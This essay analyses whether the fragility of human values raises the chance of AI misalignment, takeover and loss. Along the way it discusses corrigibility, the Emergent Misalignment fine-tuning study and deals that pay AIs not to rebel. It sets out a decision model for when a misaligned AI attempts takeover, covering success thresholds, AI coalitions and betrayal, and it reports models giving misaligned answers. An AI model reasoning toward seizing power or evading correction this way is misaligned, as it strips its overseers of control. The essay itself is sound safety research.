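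Carlsmith thinks the comparison between natural selection and AI training fails in one important way. Natural selection couldn't have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. An AI learns concepts like honesty and helpfulness early on from an enormous amount of human writing, so training can aim its motives at them, although understanding honesty doesn't by itself make an AI honest.

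He also accuses the pessimists of using evidence selectively. They treated the strange behaviour of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the rarity of such behaviour since as a sign that it is easy. That criticism seems fair, but he still finds it quite plausible that current AIs have alien motives, and his main reply assumes that they do.

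### Corrigibility and a larger target

The tolerance t depends on what the AI is for. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if it wants exactly what humans would want on ideal reflection, so that they could safely let it optimise all the future galaxies without being able to stop it. For such an AI, Carlsmith accepts something very close to F, and he agrees that current techniques are likely to miss that target.

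But he doesn't want anyone to build a sovereign. He wants AIs that follow instructions without going rogue, which includes resisting shutdown as well as taking over the world. Such AIs are usually called "corrigible", but people use the word loosely. Sometimes it means that an AI lets humans correct it or switch it off, and sometimes only that it is safe even though its values are imperfect.

Carlsmith expects corrigibility to tolerate more error because a corrigible AI needs to recognise rogue actions and reject them, while a sovereign has to find the best possible future according to its own concept of goodness. The first task is more like recognising a cat in an unusual photograph, and the second is more like producing the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier with an odd concept of a cat will get most photographs right, although someone could build an image that fools it.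 But the most cat-like image by that concept might look nothing like a cat.

He gives the example of an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI might still be honest whenever it matters, just as two people who disagree about what counts as a lie in some bizarre hypothetical can agree about nearly everything that comes up. To predict a catastrophe, you'd have to show that schmonesty and honesty differ in a situation the AI will actually meet, and that the difference would lead the AI to try to take power rather than do something odd but harmless.

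The pessimists need a claim here that Carlsmith calls the fragility of corrigibility. Suppose some set of decision rules keeps an advanced AI corrigible in new situations. The claim is that a slightly different set, which looks identical in training, would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a good argument for this. F isn't one, because it is about optimising for outcomes. If he is right, then for developers who build only corrigible systems, F does little to shrink the margin for error, and P(M|F) is close to P(M|not F).

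Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigibility is the better aim in the near term, but think the attempt will fail. People will want AIs to pursue some ambitious goals, such as making as much money as possible over ten years, and more power would help with nearly all of these goals. So the AI has a reason to look for a way around its constraints. If it won't lie, it may find a plan for taking over that doesn't strictly involve lying. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour.

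It somewhat weakens the comparison with photographs. Suppose an AI's filter for rogue plans wrongly passes one rogue plan in 10,000. An AI that occasionally comes across a rogue plan, and has no special interest in it, will almost always reject it. An AI that searches through a million rogue plans for the most profitable one will find about 100 that pass, and if the best of these beats every honest plan, the AI will choose it. This is the difference between average error and worst-case error again. How much corrigibility enlarges the target therefore depends on how hard the AI searches for rogue plans that pass its own filter.

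Carlsmith counts this among the biggest problems for corrigibility, along with giving the right weight to an AI's aversion to breaking rules. If the aversion is too weak, a big enough prize will outweigh it, and if it is too strong, the AI will be too timid to be useful. His optimism is mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research while humans still restrict what they can do.

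Yudkowsky and Soares object that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith answers that developers might increase an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to go rogue, and then train and test it at its new level. He still calls relying on alien motives in this way extremely scary and wants to move away from it as soon as possible.

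### Experiments on narrow training

Researchers can measure some of this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, sometimes declaring that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class.

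This result is evidence about aiming accuracy. Training meant to change one narrow habit changed a wide range of answers, so a small mistake in the training data may produce a large D. The result less clearly supports the book's picture of alien drives. The change depended on what the insecure code implied about the assistant's intentions, which looks more like the model picking up a familiar human idea of a bad character than developing inhuman drives.

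Thorstad had a more cheerful exchange with GPT-4o, in which he asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving the obvious moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models are much less likely than older systems to exploit a badly worded goal. But this is one conversation, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do with real power. Betley and colleagues' result also suggests that a fairly small amount of further training could change the answer.

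Neither result tests F. A test would need an AI whose values researchers knew to be slightly wrong, with enough power to optimise the world to an extreme, and a way to judge the outcome. An estimator can use experiments on narrow training to choose a row in the table, but not to work out how far apart t₁ and t₂ are.

### Five factors in the decision to attempt takeover

At the second stage the AI has a choice to make. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, describes its incentives with five factors:

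- Non-takeover satisfaction is how much the AI values the best outcome it can get without going rogue.
- Ambition is how much it values the end state in which it has taken over.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way to a successful takeover.
- Success probability is its own estimate of the chance that its favourite plan would work.
- Failed-takeover aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

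Inhibition is easy to forget because it doesn't depend on how useful power would be. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

A simplified rule, which ignores inhibition for now, shows how the other factors fit together. The AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and the human-run future, the one that follows if humans keep control, at w. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the AI attempts takeover when p is greater than w. An AI that values the human-run future at 0.99 needs a chance of success above 99%, while one that values it at 0.05 needs only a chance above 5%.

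To put the other factors back, let c be the cost to the AI of what it would have to do in a successful takeover, and let f be how far below zero a failure falls. The AI then attempts takeover when

p(1 − c) − (1 − p)f > w, which means p > (w + f) / (1 − c + f),

as long as c is less than 1. With w at 0.05 and f at 1, so that failing is as bad as succeeding is good, the threshold jumps from 5% to 52.5%. With f at 0 and c at 0.5 it is 10%. If c is above 0.95, no chance of success is high enough, however little the AI thinks of the human-run future.

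In the book's fifth chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always see a way to do slightly better with a little more matter and energy. If that's true, it shows that w is less than 1, but w could still be 0.999. Carlsmith objects that this is enough to make an AI attempt takeover only if takeover has almost no downside for it. With w at 0.999, even a slight aversion to failure or to the methods involved would deter it.

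### When fragility changes the decision

F can lower w, because a slightly misaligned AI may see little worth in a future that humans have optimised hard for their own values. In his 2024 essay on fragility, Carlsmith suggests that this helps explain why people expect humans and AIs to be enemies by default, each with almost everything to lose in a battle for the future.

Whether w falls from 0.99 to 0.05 depends on several things besides F. Humans have to optimise their own future to an extreme, which they might not do. The AI has to care about the distant future, because a mind that only cares about the next ten years won't mind extreme optimisation that comes later. It also has to realise that F is true. Carlsmith finds it a little strange to imagine AIs reasoning about the philosophy of value in this way, though he thinks a smart enough agent would notice if F were true.

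The direction of fragility also matters, because w falls when a human-run future does badly by the AI's standards, which is the reverse of F. One can be large while the other is small. Suppose one agent wants at least one paperclip to exist and another wants as many as possible. The maximiser's future fully satisfies the modest agent, but a world with only one paperclip is very bad by the maximiser's standards. A misaligned AI with modest goals might therefore have a w close to 1 and leave humans alone, even if human values were as fragile as anyone has claimed.

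F is also irrelevant if the AI's values are far from human ones. Humans don't make many paperclips even when they optimise mildly, so a paperclip maximiser has a low w whether or not value is fragile. F lowers w only for near misses, AIs that would be fairly content with a human-run future if F were false. So if an estimator believes that training produces values far from human ones, F changes their estimate little at T, just as at M.

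Even for a near miss, F changes the decision only if p lies between the two thresholds, 5% and 99% in this example. Whether or not F is true, an AI with a 1% chance of success doesn't attempt takeover, and an AI with a 99.9% chance does, even if it already expects 99% of what it wants from the human-run future. According to Carlsmith, classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that takeover will be very easy and possible in many ways. On that assumption, F has almost no effect on the chance of a takeover attempt. Carlsmith adds that roughly the same argument applies to an AI with perfect long-term values, which could do more good in charge than by waiting for quarrelsome humans to get things right. For such an AI, F affects only what happens after a takeover.

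F raises the risk in the range between the thresholds, but by less than it raises the number of attempts. Suppose a near-miss AI is equally likely to have a 1%, 30% or 99.9% chance of success, and judges its chances correctly.

- If F is false and w is 0.99, it tries only in the easiest case. Takeover has a probability of 0.999 / 3, or about 33%.
- If F is true and w is 0.05, it also tries in the middle case. Takeover has a probability of (0.30 + 0.999) / 3, or about 43%.

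F doubles the chance of a takeover attempt, from one in three to two in three, but raises the chance of a successful takeover by only ten percentage points, because the extra attempts usually fail. Doubling P(T|M) because AIs are twice as likely to attempt a takeover would therefore overestimate it.

### Ten AIs with ten goals

The discussion so far has covered one AI, or many that want the same thing. If an AI needs help from AIs with different values to take over, F also applies between the AIs, which makes a takeover less attractive.

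Suppose ten AIs would have to cooperate to take over, and they agree to divide the future equally. None of them values the others' goals at all. If worth is proportional to resources, success is worth 0.1 to each AI instead of 1, while the human-run future is still worth 0.05. An AI joins when p × 0.1 is greater than 0.05, where p is the chance of success, so p must be above 50%, compared with 5% for a single AI.

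| Who takes over | Worth of success to each AI | Worth of the human-run future | Chance of success must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, F false | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| One AI, F true | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Ten AIs with the same goal, F true | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Ten AIs with different goals, F true | 0.1 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Twenty AIs with different goals, F true | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |

With twenty or more AIs, none has anything to gain. The risk in the ten-AI case is lower than it would be if the AIs valued one another's goals but not ours, and F is a reason to think they won't. But the risk is still higher than when F is false, because 50% is much easier to reach than 99%.

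It would be easy to lean too hard on this example.

The ten AIs may be copies of one model or closely related models. They could then share a goal, and if they did, the threshold would drop back to 5%. A coalition of ten may also have a better chance of success than a single AI. The rule of equal shares also assumes that nobody cheats. An AI that expects to betray the other nine and keep everything faces the 5% threshold again, although partners who expected this would have less reason to join.

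The result also depends on how much an AI values its second galaxy compared with its first. If value rises with the square root of resources, a tenth of the future is worth about 32% as much to each AI as the whole future, and the threshold is about 16%.

### Niceness and power-sharing

If F makes AIs dangerous by lowering w, humans could try to raise w again. Carlsmith's 2024 essay discusses two ways to do this. One is niceness, which means giving some weight to how things go by someone else's standards. If the people who run the future care a little about what the AI wants, they will do some of their optimising on its behalf. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that some human value systems already include niceness, at least towards certain kinds of beings. Niceness takes some skill, because you have to know what the other party wants and not substitute what you would want in their place.

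The other is deliberate power-sharing, through institutions and commitments that don't rely on anyone's kindness. Suppose humans promise an AI a fifth of the future's resources to use as it likes, and the rest is worth as little to it as before. Then w rises from 0.05 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and the AI needs a 24% chance of success, instead of 5%, for a takeover to be worth attempting. The promise has to be credible. If the AI thinks humans are only 50% likely to keep their word, w is only 0.145.

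A fifth of the future is a lot to give up. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) suggest reducing this amount by training AIs so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it were misaligned, it would often choose a modest payment it was likely to receive over a rebellion that would probably fail.

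The square-root rule shows how much this could help. Suppose humans offer an AI 1% of the resources it would gain from a takeover, and the human-run future is otherwise worth nothing to it. If value is proportional to resources, the AI rebels whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If value grows with the square root of resources, the payment is worth 10% as much to the AI as a takeover, so it rebels only when its chance is above 10%. A 4% payment raises that threshold to 20%. Paying in resources also avoids some of the trouble with F, because the AI can use them however it likes and humans don't have to understand its odd values to satisfy them.

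Risk aversion about resources also makes the target larger, but in a different way from corrigibility. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, describes it as "a broad target" that developers can reward accurately. A risk-averse AI whose goals fall entirely outside the region of acceptable values could still be willing to make a deal. Developers could, for example, pay AIs to reveal that they are misaligned.

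The proposal helps least with the AIs that could most easily take over. Forethought acknowledges that the condition behind the proposal fails for AIs powerful enough to be nearly certain of succeeding if they rebelled. Under the square-root rule, an AI with a 99.9% chance of success would need to be offered about 99.8% of everything to prefer the deal. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also worried that deals would leave only unstoppable AIs to rebel, so humans would lose the warning they might get from a failed rebellion. The reply was that an AI paid to produce compelling evidence of its own misalignment would give a similar warning without the damage. That may be right, but people could find a failed rebellion much harder to explain away than evidence an AI was paid to provide.

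## How much a near-miss outcome is worth

If safeguards and deals fail and a misaligned AI takes over, the remaining question is whether the future it makes is nearly worthless by human standards (L). F affects this stage more directly than the earlier ones because it is a claim about near-miss outcomes, which are futures shaped by values close to, but not the same as, the intended ones.

It still doesn't determine L for every AI. Suppose 70% of the AIs that might take over have values far from human ones and 30% are near misses. If the distant ones always produce worthless futures, then P(L|M,T) is 100% if every near miss is also worthless, and 70% if none is. Someone who expects only distant values, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, can put P(L|M,T) close to 100% without taking a view on F.

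### What a yes-or-no stage hides

L is either true or false, but the value of a future comes in degrees. Suppose the best future humanity could realistically achieve is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and "nearly worthless" means below 0.05. A future worth 0.04 then counts as a loss and one worth 0.06 doesn't, although they hardly differ, while futures worth 0.06 and 0.6 count as the same result. Two estimators could both assign L a probability of 95%, Carlsmith's figure for his similar premise, while one expects the futures in the remaining 5% to be wonderful and the other expects them to be slightly better than nothing.

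In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi say they don't think likely futures are all either extremely good or nearly worthless. If they were, the paper argues, an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense. Bad futures also vary a lot. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures without humans could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain, so some of them should be assigned a negative value.

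### Why a near miss might be worth almost nothing

The closest thing to a formal argument for F that Carlsmith has seen, he writes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), is "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. The extremal version goes roughly like this:

1. The right values and the slightly wrong ones agree fairly well about familiar options.
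2. An extreme optimiser searches a much larger space of options.
3. In that larger space, the two sets of values are no longer correlated.
4. So learning that an option is the best by the wrong values tells us nothing about its worth by the right ones. We should expect it to be worth as much as an option picked at random.
5. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing.

Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that they split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but their ideal universes might have nothing in common.

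The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose, for illustration, that options' scores under the two value systems follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, even among the strangest options. Then an option that scores six standard deviations above average under the wrong values scores, on average, three above average under the right ones. If an average option is worth nothing, the AI's favourite is worth about half as much as the best available. It would be nearly worthless only if the correlation fell almost to zero, and Carlsmith says that people would need to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

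Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about ignored attributes also supports this conclusion. The value lost when a future lacks one attribute depends on how the attributes combine. If five attributes count equally, losing one leaves 80% of the value if their values add up, but nothing if they multiply.

### How narrow the set of near-best futures is

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, think multiplication is often the better model. They ask how many of the futures open to a surviving civilisation would achieve most of what was possible if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. Their essay isn't mainly about AI takeover.

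"No Easy Eutopia" defines a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least half that value, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, has at least 90% of it. These percentages are defined by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best feasible future if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between that future and extinction.

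To show how one flaw could remove so much of a future's value, "No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely on a restored Earth or beyond it, with very little suffering. If value grows with the number of good lives, this seemingly near-ideal society wastes nearly all the resources it could have reached. A future could also fail by mishandling digital minds or misunderstanding well-being. One made up of machines in constant bliss might be perfect to someone who cares only about pleasant experience and nearly worthless to someone who thinks a good life needs friendship and knowledge.

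The paper's toy model gives each of several factors an independent random score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores to get the value of the future. The paper's figures fit a version with five factors, in which the average future is worth about 0.03, although the average score on each factor is 0.5. Half of all futures are worth less than 0.01. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half that value.

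A near miss differs from a random draw, though. If an AI scores 0.9 on all five factors, the future is worth 0.59. If it scores 1 on four of them and 0.01 on the fifth, the future is worth 0.01, even though the average score is still about 0.8. Multiplying the factors therefore supports F much less when the errors are small on every factor than when they leave one factor out.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few futures as mostly great. Views that treat value as proportional to resources are one example. On these views, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Using every galaxy wouldn't be enough either. They think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all others, so the resources would have to go to something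 very specific.

"No Easy Eutopia" argues that most views with an upper limit on value are also fussy, meaning they count few possible futures as mostly great, though they may seem less demanding. Suppose a single star system of happy lives gets you halfway to the limit, and the view totals suffering separately in the same way. Then one star system of misery, among all the stars within reach, takes away as much value as the happy one added. Adding up good and bad together before applying the limit avoids this, but it also has odd results. A million galaxies of good lives and a million of equally bad ones would cancel out, and adding one happy star system would then make the future mostly great.

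They conclude that the target is narrow, but not that society will miss it, since people might deliberately aim for it. An estimate of L also depends on how much a miss is worth. A future worth 0.4 is neither mostly great nor nearly worthless, and a small fraction of an enormous quantity may still be a lot. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* observes that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value needn't be barren or hollow. It could be better than anything people have known.

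### What a near miss might keep

The most direct reason to expect a near miss to keep much of its value is that the AI would still want many of the right things. If it wants friendship, beauty and discovery but cares too little about privacy, much of what it builds might be good. This argument is strongest if a future's value is the sum of the values of its separate goods, and if the AI gives some goods the wrong weight rather than leaving them out. But on a fussy view, in which only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, wanting roughly the right things may not be enough, because two kinds of happy mind that fit the same description could differ greatly in value per unit of resources.

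Alternatively, the AI may not want very much. If it can get nearly everything it cares about from one galaxy, it gives up little by leaving the others to somebody else. That helps only if nobody with worse values takes them. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI will probably have at least one desire it can never fully satisfy, the AI could take all the other galaxies to pursue that desire.

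An AI could also care slightly about what humans want. The author of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* works out how little care it would take to keep people alive. After a takeover, the AI's industry might expand until it boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart. Sparing humans would probably delay this by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. In the long run the delay would probably cost well under a billionth of the resources the AI could reach. The author thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least this much motivation, either because they care or because someone else would pay them to, and about 70% likely that it would be there and be enough. (An AI in a hurry might refuse to wait, and rival AIs might be racing each other.)

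The essay's overall guess is that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Some of the deaths would happen during the takeover itself, when killing people might be useful to the AI, and a slight liking for humans wouldn't prevent the AI from doing so.

A commenter replied that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, you buy only peaches rather than buying apples 1% of the time. A billionth of the reachable universe still contains whole galaxies, which the AI could use for what it likes best. The essay's author answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a little in actual decisions, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an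 AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would have no such reluctance. I think they disagree about what trained AIs will want, which can't be resolved by arithmetic.

Even if humans survive, the future may not keep much of its value. Suppose the AI leaves them the solar system and they build a common-sense utopia there. In an example with invented numbers, Moorhouse and MacAskill give such a society a value of 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. Equal confidence in the three views gives an average of about 0.53. This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every view, and other ways of comparing the views give quite different answers. According to the essay on fatalities, the future would probably be much less good after a takeover even if humans don't die out.

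### When caring about minds makes things worse

Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that some near misses could be worse than a universe of paperclips. A paperclip maximiser has little reason to fill the universe with minds. An AI that is nearly right about human values might create enormous numbers of them, and they could suffer if it gets something wrong about their welfare.

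Tomasik's extreme example, SignFlip, is an AI that represents human values perfectly except for one misplaced minus sign, so it minimises what people value instead of maximising it. The more precisely its designers specified those values, the worse the result. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic, and engineers could guard against it with error-correcting memory and independent checks. But he finds the same kind of mistake in ordinary life. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a warning about his email account was genuine. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

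MisconfiguredMinds is a somewhat more plausible case. Humans ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures have severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

These cases matter most to people whose main aim is to prevent suffering. Suppose, as Tomasik does, that by default the future will contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Preventing all of it would remove only that millionth, while SignFlip would produce the maximum. On this very simple calculation, teaching an AI to oppose suffering does more harm than good if the chance of SignFlip is above one in a million. The same error would matter little to someone who wanted more paperclips, since most futures contain almost none to lose.

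Better alignment could therefore increase the risk from near misses for a while. With no alignment research, AIs would be too far from human values to produce near misses, and with perfect research there would be none. The risk must peak somewhere in between, though Tomasik doesn't know which side of the peak we are on.

He isn't sure that near misses cause more suffering overall, either. An AI in a MisconfiguredMinds future might at least avoid simulating torture, while a paperclip maximiser would be willing to simulate creatures in agony if that were useful for its work. His argument does show that F can understate the problem, because it claims only that futures are worth little. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises the same objection to a model that multiplies scores between 0 and 1, which can never produce a negative number. L should therefore cover futures that are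 nearly worthless *or worse*, and an estimator needs a scale that can go below zero.

### Fragility between humans

All these values describe the future after takeover. The loss also depends on how good the future would have been without takeover, and F may lower that estimate too. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith points out that the extremal Goodhart argument applies to any two value systems that differ, not just to an AI's and a human's, and people's values differ from one another.

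Some of the differences between people's values are ones that Yudkowsky uses to show that value is fragile. Carlsmith has friends who would be glad to repeat an optimal experience forever, or to have it inside a machine with no contact with reality. If they would still think so on reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Yet the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarians' might be empty. Even two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure.

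Soares expects the first AI minds to be made of badly connected parts, with final goals that depend on how the minds resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith replies that human minds seem much like that too. People correct their false beliefs about bridges when the bridges fall down, but events may never correct their choice of what to value.

Taken far enough, this reasoning leaves you trusting only yourself, and then not even yourself tomorrow, because reading a book might change you slightly. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and says Yudkowsky does too. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, and he argues that anyone who relies on F needs a reason to stop before reaching that conclusion.

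A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* suspects that the argument proves too much. If adding powerful beings with different values makes the world worse for you, then ordinary population growth should be bad for you, and it doesn't seem to be. Another commenter replies that ordinary life is the wrong test, because new neighbours don't gain control of the universe and nearly all of them want to keep the oxygen in the atmosphere. That reply seems right to me as a defence of Carlsmith, and it may also help explain why a human-run future might escape the problem.

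### The loss from takeover

Let h be the worth of the human-run future and a the worth of the future after takeover by a near-miss AI. The loss from takeover is h − a. With some invented values, it looks like this:

| | Human-run future (h) | After takeover (a) | Loss (h − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F is false | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| F applies to humans and AI | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| F applies only to AI | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

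If F applies to both, the loss from takeover falls by about a third, from 0.30 to 0.19. Meanwhile L goes from false to true, because a future worth 0.5 isn't nearly worthless and one worth 0.01 is. An estimator who records only L will see the stage get worse, although takeover now costs less. (In relative terms it does get worse, since takeover destroys 95% of the value of the human-run future instead of 37.5%.)

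F raises the loss only if it lowers a by more than it lowers h. If a falls to 0.01, the loss rises as long as the human-run future is still worth more than 0.31. Someone who believes F but isn't sure whether it applies to humans can take a weighted average of the last two rows. The expected loss given takeover is then above 0.30 if the chance that humans are exempt is more than about 18%.

These numbers could easily be different. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) expects that even if we survive, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been, which suggests a low h whether or not an AI takes over. But if the near miss creates great suffering and a is −1, the loss is 1.2 even when h is only 0.2.

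### Reasons to treat humans differently

The last row of the table, where takeover loses the most value, is plausible only if there is some reason a human-run future would still be valuable when F is true. One possible reason is that humans would reach much the same values if they thought for long enough. We have similar brains, bodies and upbringings, and AIs don't share all of these. Carlsmith calls this kind of convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". If F is true, human values have to end up within a very small tolerance of one another, not just closer to one another than to AIs' values, and nobody has shown that shared biology brings them that close. Commenters in the same LessWrong discussion disagree about whether Yudkowsky expects this convergence.

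Shared biology may do better at ruling out the worst futures. Tomasik thinks drifting human values are somewhat dangerous, but perhaps less so than a near-miss AI, because basic human instincts would probably stop most people from wanting to maximize suffering. He adds that for thousands of years many believers have thought it just for most of humanity to suffer eternal torture, so the protection has limits. People can also do great harm without meaning to. According to *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, aligning powerful AI with our current values could make our moral blind spots permanent.

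A more promising reason is that power may stay divided. Carlsmith notes that much of the trouble comes from imagining *any* agent becoming dictator of the reachable universe and optimising it to the limit. Humans have never agreed about everything, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop any of them from gaining unlimited power. If a human-run future keeps those checks, perhaps nobody will optimise the whole of it hard enough for F to apply.

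If human-run futures are exempt from the worry about fragile value because people keep one another in check, then a future in which many AIs took over and did the same would be exempt too. Carlsmith is wary of taking much comfort from that, since a universe divided between makers of staples and makers of thumbtacks might not be much better than one full of paperclips. A human-run future divided between people with slightly different ideas of bliss could have the same problem. The exemption would also disappear if one person or a small group used AI to seize control.

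A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that most of us value other people's wishes for their own sake, and that a world made up only of people who don't would be a disaster. The commenter who raised population growth thinks the world runs mostly on self-interest, and that AIs might have some kindness too. If they do, that kindness should raise a as well as h.

Trade could help where people's kindness is not enough. In a human-run future, some people would probably hold roughly the right values and control some of the resources. If they used a tenth of all resources perfectly, the future would be worth about 0.1, even assuming that value is proportional to resources and everyone else's share is worthless. They could get more by bargaining with people who want different things. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) put more hope in partial agreement combined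 with trade than in everyone reaching the same values. They see extortion as the danger. Someone who knows that you hate suffering can threaten to create it unless you meet their demands, and this could wipe out the gains from trade.

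## When assuming independence makes the total too low or too high

If an estimator averages each stage's probability over their uncertainty about F and then multiplies the averages, they are treating the stages as independent. When F makes every stage more likely, this makes the total too low. But when disaster can happen by more than one route and F makes each route more likely, treating the routes as independent makes the total too high.

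### Three stages with one shared premise

Suppose an estimator thinks F is as likely to be true as false, and gives the stages these invented probabilities.

| | F is true | F is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, P(M) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Takeover given misalignment, P(T\|M) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loss given both, P(L\|M,T) | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.38 | 0.021 | 0.2005 |

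If value is fragile, the chance that the first three stages all occur is 0.38, and if it isn't, the chance is 0.021. Each case has a probability of one half, so the total is 0.2005, or about 20%. Multiplying the three stages' average probabilities, as if the stages were independent, gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.13, which is about a third too low.

Each average is half the sum of its two cases, so multiplying the three averages gives eight equally weighted combinations. The error comes from six of these, which are impossible because F is true at one stage and false at another. One, for example, pairs the misalignment figure for a world where value is fragile with the loss figure for a world where it isn't.

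The estimator can reach the correct total one stage at a time by updating their belief in F along the way.

1. P(M) is 0.5. The case where F is true contributes 0.4 of that, so if misalignment occurs, belief in F should rise from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.
2. P(T|M) is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, not 0.4. If takeover occurs too, belief in F should rise to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.46 = 0.87.
3. P(L|M,T) is 0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.35 = 0.872, not 0.65.

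The product is 0.5 × 0.46 × 0.872, or 0.2005 before rounding. Most of the correction comes at the last stage, where the estimator has the most evidence for F and F makes the biggest difference to the odds.

Taking a plain average of 0.38 and 0.021 is the right way to handle uncertainty about which world we live in. A commenter on *Dissolving AI risk parameter uncertainty in AI future* gives the example of a fair coin that decides which of two biased coins to toss next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. Before the first toss, the chance that the second toss lands heads is 50%, the plain average. The geometric mean (the square root of 0.99 × 0.01) gives about 10% for heads and also about 10% for tails, which can't both be right because the two must add up to 100%.

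Others in the discussion prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives the right answer in the coin example. The commenter accepts that method for pooling several people's forecasts, but not for deciding how one uncertain person should bet. In the three-stage example, the geometric mean would give about 10%, half the correct total.

### Chebyshev's association inequality

The size of the error follows a simple formula. Let p be the probability of F. Suppose one stage has probability a₁ if F is true and a₀ if it is false, and the next has b₁ and b₀. Then

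P(both stages) = (average of a) × (average of b) + p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀).

For misalignment and takeover, this gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.23. We can add the third stage by treating the first two as a single stage with a probability of 0.4 if F is true and 0.06 if it is false. The total is again 0.23 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.34 × 0.6 = 0.2005.

The last term in the formula can't be negative if both stages rise with F. This is a special case of Chebyshev's association inequality, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Chebyshev inequality* dates to 1882. The general version also covers an F that comes in degrees. Let f(x) and g(x) be the probabilities of two stages when value is fragile to degree x, and suppose both rise with x. Draw two degrees of fragility, x and y, independently from the estimator's beliefs. Then

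[f(x) − f(y)] × [g(x) − g(y)] ≥ 0,

because the two brackets never have opposite signs. The average of the left-hand side is 2(E[fg] − E[f]E[g]), where E means the average over the estimator's beliefs about fragility. So E[fg] is at least E[f]E[g], and the true chance of both stages is at least the product of their averages.

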